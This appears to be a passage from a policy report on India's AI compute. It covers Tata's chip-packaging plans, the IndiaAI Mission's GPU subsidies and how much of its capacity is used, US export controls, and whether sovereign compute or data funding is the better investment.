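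At the Semicon India 2026 trade show, Tata Electronics' chief executive read out a list of 16 memoranda of understanding (MoUs). *Tata Electronics put 16 MoUs on the record at Semicon India* (Hsiao, 2026) found only five of them in the company's own announcements. One agreement from that month, with the Japanese component maker Enomoto, covers preparing Jagiroad for packaging. In November, Tata added a research and training agreement with IIT Guwahati, an engineering institute in Assam. In its roadmap, NITI Aayog warns against "low impact MoUs" and asks for milestones for each partnership.

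Tata's more definite packaging plans are for products other than AI hardware. It has agreed to make car modules for Qualcomm and to set up a framework with Japan's ROHM for manufacturing power semiconductors. As of early December 2026, Tata appears to have announced no orders to package AI accelerators or to supply interposers, bridges or silicon capacitors for them.

### Glass in Odisha and memory in Gujarat

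The glass-packaging plant approved for Bhubaneswar, in Odisha, has a more direct link to AI hardware. The American company 3D Glass Solutions plans to make glass interposers there, among other products. The plant would cost ₹1,944 crore, about 7% as much as Jagiroad.

Glass is stiff and flat, and manufacturers can process it in large rectangular panels, whereas cutting big rectangular interposers from a round silicon wafer wastes a lot of the wafer. TSMC is developing a panel-based successor to CoWoS, with pilot production planned for mid-2027 and mass production for Nvidia in 2028–29. If panels replace wafers, 3D Glass Solutions' Odisha plant could benefit, while Dholera might be ready to make silicon interposers just as the largest accelerators stop using them. But the Odisha plant would still need a customer such as TSMC or Intel, and ISM's list gives no customers.

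Micron's plant at Sanand, in Gujarat, packages memory. Its products are DRAM (a computer's working memory), flash memory and solid-state drives. ISM lists servers among their uses, and an AI server needs all three. The listed products don't include HBM, and ordinary flip-chip and wire-bond lines can't build HBM stacks.

Indian server makers have to compete with cloud companies even for memory packaged at Micron's plant in Sanand, Gujarat. The memory dies come from Micron's fabs abroad, and Micron owns the finished products and chooses the buyers. PSMC's president expects the DRAM shortage to last through 2027, with cloud companies reserving capacity years ahead.

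### Would packaging give India leverage?

Packaging accelerators at Jagiroad would bring India revenue, skilled jobs and experience with difficult assembly, but it would not give India control of the chips. In contract packaging, the customer normally supplies the dies, pays for the work and takes the product back. Nvidia or Google would still decide who gets the chips, and could stop sending dies if it objected to India's actions, which would leave the plant idle.

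Beyond revenue, NITI Aayog's roadmap aims to make India one of the top three places for OSAT and advanced packaging by 2035. It urges India to specialise in "potential choke points" so that the global industry can't do without the country.

There is good evidence that packaging can be a choke point. In October 2025, Nvidia's Blackwell chips made in Arizona still had to go to Taiwan to be finished, according to I-Connect007. The United States had a factory for the most difficult part of the chip but couldn't complete the rest domestically. CoWoS packaging has been scarce since 2023, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* suggests that TSMC can charge more because of the shortage.

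But TSMC is a poor guide to what Tata could achieve. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) traces TSMC's bargaining power to its lead in process technology and its manufacturing scale, and Tata has neither. Malaysia is a closer comparison. About $1.3 billion of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) reportedly went there, so analysts think Intel's Malaysian plants are now packaging AI chips that TSMC didn't have the capacity to package. That makes the country more important to the supply chain, but Intel runs the plants and its customers own the chips.

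The shortage has also pushed customers to find alternatives, including Amkor, ASE's subsidiary SPIL and EMIB. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, has welcomed rivals' packaging capacity because it helps TSMC sell more wafers. New packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to Chen. Even if qualifying a new line took another year, a customer could probably replace a small Indian plant within two years.

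For India to have leverage, Jagiroad would need enough advanced capacity that customers couldn't quickly move elsewhere, at a time when other plants were full. Tata would also need to control the technology, since a licensor such as Intel could withdraw its support. And India would have to withstand a dispute better than its customers could. Threatening to hold back finished accelerators might work once, but it would drive away future customers.

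Negotiating a share of the output is more promising. Suppose Jagiroad one day handled 10,000 CoWoS-type wafers a month, about 5% of the industry's 2026 capacity. At ten packages a wafer, that would be around 100,000 accelerators. If the contract gave Indian buyers first refusal on 2% of them at the market price, those buyers could count on 2,000 a month. Tata would have to ask for this clause before building the line, while the customer still needed the capacity, and the government could make the clause a condition of the subsidy. None of Tata's announced agreements includes one.

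## How India buys AI processors, and the case for sovereign compute

Private companies import India's AI accelerators, mostly from Nvidia, and rent them out from data centres in India. The government pays part of the rental cost for users it approves. The United States can still restrict further supplies.

### How the IndiaAI Mission works

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme, in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,372 crore (about $1.1 billion) over five years. Compute gets ₹4,563 crore, or 44%, as Agrawal reported in *Big chunk of India AI Mission fund to go into AI compute* (2024). The government prefers to subsidise access rather than fund data centres directly, according to Outlook Business' *India to Drive Private Investment in AI Infra by Subsidising Compute*. The scheme works as follows:

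1. The government invites cloud companies to bid. The first tender opened in August 2024 and drew 19 bidders, according to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *IndiaAI Mission* (2024).
2. For each type of chip, the lowest bid becomes the price, and other bidders can join by matching it. Ten companies had done so by February 2025, as Agrawal reported in *10 Firms Set To Provide 14K GPUs* (2025).
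3. The ministry puts these companies on a list of approved providers, which it calls empanelment. They buy and host the chips. They get users only after installing the chips and connecting them to the government's online portal, according to Communications Today.
4. Start-ups, researchers, small businesses and public bodies apply through the portal. Requests for under 5,000 GPU-hours, enough to run eight GPUs for 26 days, get automatic monthly approval. A committee reviews larger ones, as Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) explains. Takshashila is a think tank in Bengaluru.
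5. The user rents the chips, and the government pays up to 40% of the cost.

The table shows the lowest bids for one hour of on-demand use of one GPU, as listed in the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025). The last column shows the price after deducting the full 40%.

| Chip | Lowest bid | Price to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | ₹323 | ₹194 |
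| AMD MI300X | ₹168 | ₹101 |
| Nvidia H100 | ₹153 | ₹92 |
| Intel Gaudi 2 | ₹58 | ₹35 |
| Nvidia L4 | ₹45 | ₹27 |

The government's best-known price, about ₹65 an hour, is an average across all types of chip. A user who needs H100s to train a model pays ₹92 an hour, a figure also reported in Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission* (2025).

Developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build on, may get better terms. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* cites an unnamed source who said the government covers their whole compute bill. But the reported terms for Sarvam, the best-known of these start-ups, match the ordinary 40% rate. The website veda.ng, relaying press reports, gives a subsidy of ₹98.68 crore on a bill of ₹246.71 crore. The government expects a 1–2% stake in Sarvam in return, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre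 May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*.

The approved chips come from Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google, all American companies. Nvidia's H100 and H200 made up 77% of the 18,693 GPUs in the first round, based on figures in Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026).

### How many processors India has, and how many it uses

Published counts of the Mission's GPUs range from about 7,000 to 38,000, mostly because they count GPUs at different stages. In the table below, the March 2025 figure comes from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Democratization of AI Infrastructure* (2025) and the May figure from the ministry's price announcement. The number installed comes from Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*, and the March 2026 count from *IndiaAI Mission onboards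 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). The last three rows are less certain because they come from veda.ng, which took them from an Economic Times report about a letter from IndiaAI to providers.

| Stage | GPUs | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Offered at the lowest bid prices | 14,517 | March 2025 |
| Offered after further bidding | 34,333 | May 2025 |
| Installed | about 17,300 | June 2025 |
| "Onboarded" | 38,231 | March 2026 |
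| Committed by providers | 33,099 | by August 2026 |
| Assigned to users | 12,638 | by August 2026 |
| Actually in use | 7,418 | by August 2026 |

The government's Digital India website still listed the total as "more than 38 thousand" in November 2026. "Onboarded" GPUs are ones that providers have agreed to supply, and they need not be new. Of the first 14,000 or so, more than 10,000 were already available at companies such as Yotta, E2E Networks and Tata Communications, according to Agrawal.

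Takshashila counted 15,114 GPUs in use in February 2026, twice the number in the letter. That count may include chips that users had reserved but were not running. Even so, it is only about 40% of the onboarded total.

ANI reported in *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) that the government had approved 237 projects and 9.3 million GPU-hours by August 2026. That would keep 38,000 GPUs busy for only about ten days. It can't be the Mission's total use, because Sarvam's reported allocation of 4,096 H100s for six months comes to about 18 million hours, nearly twice the official figure. The official figure therefore probably leaves out the big foundation-model projects. The 9.3 million hours average about 39,000 per project, enough to run eight GPUs for nearly seven months.

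Takshashila blames slow approvals for the low use. *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026) reports other complaints from users. Abhijeet Kate, a cloud consultant, says a seven-day cap on leases puts fine-tuning runs at risk. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research arm of the Indian Institute of Science, says many of the GPUs are better suited to running models than to training the largest ones. Subbarao also points to past breakdowns at AIRAWAT, a government AI supercomputer.

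The government has responded by letting providers sell spare capacity worldwide at commercial rates. In a new round for 10,000 GPUs, it also plans to buy five years of GPU time itself and pass it on to users, according to Business Standard. If that covers every hour, the government would be buying 438 million GPU-hours. At the earlier average bid of ₹115 per GPU-hour, this would cost about ₹5,000 crore, more than the Mission's entire compute budget, although users' payments would recover some of it.

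The Mission has spent little so far. IndiaAI had received ₹401 crore by February 2026, according to veda.ng, and its budget for 2026–27 is ₹1,000 crore. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) reports that over 85% of compute subsidies went to Indian foundation models. Its subsidy total of more than ₹1,100 crore is far more than IndiaAI had received, so Outlook Business's figure of about ₹112 crore is more plausible.

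### Private companies are ordering far more

In August 2026 Yotta, the Mission's largest supplier, said it was "in the process of ordering" 95,000 Nvidia GPUs: 50,000 from the new Vera Rubin generation and 45,000 GB300s from the Blackwell generation. The Vera Rubin chips and their networking would cost about $7.5 billion, according to Business Standard's *Yotta to order 50K Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs* (2026). At that price, $150,000 per GPU, the Mission's five-year compute budget would buy only about 3,200.

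Yotta expects deliveries between March and June 2027 for a 120 MW data centre in Delhi. If the site housed only the Vera Rubin GPUs, it could supply each with 2.4 kW, including its share of cooling and networking. With all 95,000 chips there, each would get less than 1.3 kW, so many of the GB300s would probably have to go elsewhere.

AMI Intelligence, part of the Indian energy group Greenko, has placed a smaller but binding order for 9,000 Vera Rubin GPUs. For comparison, Abhishek Singh, an IT ministry official, put India's total at about 62,000 GPUs and its need at 100,000 to 200,000, according to Convergence Now's *MeitY's Abhishek Singh*.

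The Tata Group is already in this business through Tata Communications, one of the Mission's approved providers. In November 2025, Tata Consultancy Services, the group's IT company, announced a data-centre venture called HyperVault with the American investor TPG. Neither business needs chips from Tata Electronics' plants at Dholera and Jagiroad to rent out Nvidia processors.

The government has also ordered its own system, rated at about 1.1 exaflops (1.1 billion billion operations a second), for a state data centre in Delhi. That equals about 550 H100s if the rating refers to 8-bit arithmetic, or about 1,100 if it refers to 16-bit.

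### Idle chips and a shortage at the same time

While the Mission struggles to find users, other Indian companies can't get enough GPUs. Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) reports that the payments company Juspay has the money to buy them but has to wait three to six months for deliveries. The investor Ashish Taneja says a team can lose a quarter this way. Suppliers favour customers who commit for three years, which is hard for a start-up that doesn't know how much it will need.

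The Mission offers short leases for approved projects, which often isn't what these companies want. Juspay, for example, wants GPUs under its own control to run open models, so that its costs don't rise with every token. Some of the Mission's unused capacity may also be chips that providers have promised but not yet installed.

The memory shortage and limited electricity add to the problem. Rajesh Chhabra of the software company Acronis told Singh that power supply and grid reliability could become as serious a constraint as the GPU shortage. In Business Today's *India's AI ambitions need more than data centres and GPUs* (2026), Jay Chandan, chief executive of Yotta's partner Gorilla Technology, lists power, capital costs and dependence on foreign chips as obstacles. Larger companies could secure the best sites and power connections first, leaving start-ups short even after chip deliveries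 improve.

### What the United States allows

American export rules cover Nvidia's chips even though TSMC makes them in Taiwan. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the much broader AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. India was in the second tier, where buyers needed a licence (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Most countries in that tier also faced a cap of roughly 50,000 H100-class GPUs through 2027, which Yotta's planned order alone would have exceeded. Approved data-centre operators could import more.

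The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before its main requirements took effect, and began to promote American AI exports instead. An executive order in July 2025 set up a programme to sell complete packages of chips, servers and models abroad, according to ISAS (2026), a research institute in Singapore. In February 2026 India and the United States announced an interim trade framework that includes more trade in GPUs, and promised to coordinate more closely on export controls (Business Today, 2026). India also signed the declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for AI and chips.

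None of this guarantees supply. The trade framework didn't change the export rules, as Business Today (2026) noted a few days later. Just Security calls India's status as a US "Major Defense Partner" a grey area for technology transfer, and says licences generally come faster for formal allies. Indian providers that sell computing power abroad must also follow US restrictions on China. US policy towards India went from licensing to active promotion in little more than a year, and a future administration could reverse it just as fast.

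### Four degrees of control

"Sovereign compute" can mean anything from a data centre in Mumbai to a fully Indian chip. Four degrees of control matter, and the IndiaAI Mission provides only some of them.

| Degree of control | What it protects against | Does the Mission supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Location in India | Losing access to computers abroad | Yes |
| Indian ownership | A foreign owner ending the service | Mostly |
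| Freedom from foreign legal control | Foreign sanctions, court orders and export rules | Only in part |
| Ability to replace the hardware | Breakdown, ageing and a halt to imports | No |

Most of the main providers are Indian, including Yotta, Reliance's Jio Platforms and Tata Communications. But Netmagic, which set some of the lowest H100 and H200 prices, belongs to Japan's NTT. The Mission's price list also includes Amazon's Inferentia and Trainium chips, offered through an Indian reseller. Amazon keeps those chips in its own cloud, so their users still depend on an American company.

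Foreign law can affect Indian customers of such companies. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, because of European sanctions. It restored them within days, after Nayara went to court. American authorities can also demand data that American cloud companies store abroad. Renting from an Indian-owned provider removes much of this risk, but American export rules still apply to the chips after the sale.

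Replacing the hardware is the hardest part. In November 2026 the government was still finalising a roadmap for an Indian GPU, according to Open Magazine's *India Aims to Become Global AI Application Capital, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw*. Even a good Indian design would need a foreign foundry to manufacture it.

Software also makes it harder to switch from Nvidia. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) treats compute as a stack of hardware, software and infrastructure. Nvidia controls an important part of the software through CUDA, the system developers use to program its GPUs. The Takshashila Institution (2026) wants India to fund open-source software that works on any company's GPUs. This would help Indian buyers bargain with Nvidia by making AMD a real alternative. It would do little against an American export ban, which would presumably cover both companies.

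### Is sovereign compute worth paying for?

The best reason to have accelerators in India is to protect against a cut-off. A foreign cloud company can end access in a day, but if the United States stopped exports, the GPUs already in Indian data centres would keep working. India would then have several years to find another supplier or repair relations with the old one. That matters most for hospitals, banks and public services that have come to depend on AI.

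A cut-off may be unlikely, and diplomacy may protect India's access to processors more cheaply than sovereign compute. Takshashila recommends securing access through Pax Silica, and ISAS argues that the United States needs India's engineers and its market. But good relations can sour, so it also makes sense to keep a reserve of compute for essential services, though not enough for every chatbot. The current scheme isn't designed as a reserve. It lets providers sell their spare capacity abroad, so the government would need a contractual right to take that capacity back in an emergency.

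Protecting sensitive data is a narrower reason for sovereign compute. Health records, tax files and military data should stay out of reach of foreign courts, which requires an Indian-owned provider as well as a server in India. This justifies a modest, well-protected pool of processors, such as the government's planned system in Delhi, but not moving all AI work to Indian providers, some of which may be worse than Amazon or Google at keeping hackers out.

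Supporters of sovereign compute also point to the Indian-language models that the Mission has helped to produce, including Sarvam's models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters and BharatGen's multilingual ones. But the developers could have trained these on rented GPUs in Singapore, so the models support the case for funding compute, not specifically for locating it in India. Many start-ups can also adapt an open model instead of training one from scratch, and Takshashila recommends keeping American, Chinese and Indian models available.

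Cheap access helps researchers, who otherwise pay cloud prices set in dollars. Takshashila would rather give them vouchers for any cloud that meets open standards, including Amazon's, on condition that they publish their models and data. Researchers could then start work almost immediately, without waiting for a committee. But some of the subsidy would go to foreign clouds, which gives up the control that sovereign compute is meant to provide. For most university research, starting sooner is probably worth more than that control.

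### Should the money go to data instead?

In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (2026), the physicist Nishant Sahdev argues that additional AI funding should go to data. Sahdev writes that compute gets cheaper every year without India's help, while good Indian-language data is becoming scarcer as machine-written text fills the web and some languages lose their last fluent speakers. Sahdev would pay people to record these languages and digitise court records, radio archives and university theses. The Mission gives compute 23 times as much as its datasets platform, which gets ₹199.55 crore according to Elets eGov's *IndiaAI Mission*. Subbarao shares the concern, telling Singh that "50,000 H100s will not save you" without enough Indian-language text.

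The shortages of late 2026 weaken the argument for waiting until prices fall. Compute may get cheaper over a decade, but that doesn't help a company that needs GPUs this quarter. The founder of CynLr, a robotics company, told Business Standard that prices for industrial-grade chipsets sometimes swing by a factor of two or three. A country that waits also loses the models and experience it could have gained in the meantime.

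Sahdev's argument against buying chips before anyone needs them is stronger. If performance per dollar keeps doubling every 1.7 years, as Epoch AI calculates, a buyer who waits a year gets about 50% more computing for the same money. Sahdev says India is buying a perishable good, but until now private providers have owned the GPUs and carried most of the risk that they lose value. The plan to buy five years of GPU time would shift much of that risk to the government, which already struggles to find users for the GPUs it has.

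The Mission can afford to do more of both. Doubling the datasets budget would cost about 4% of the compute allocation, and the Mission still hadn't spent most of its money in early 2026. Recording a dying language is more urgent than ordering GPUs that nobody has asked to use, since the GPUs can be ordered under a later budget.
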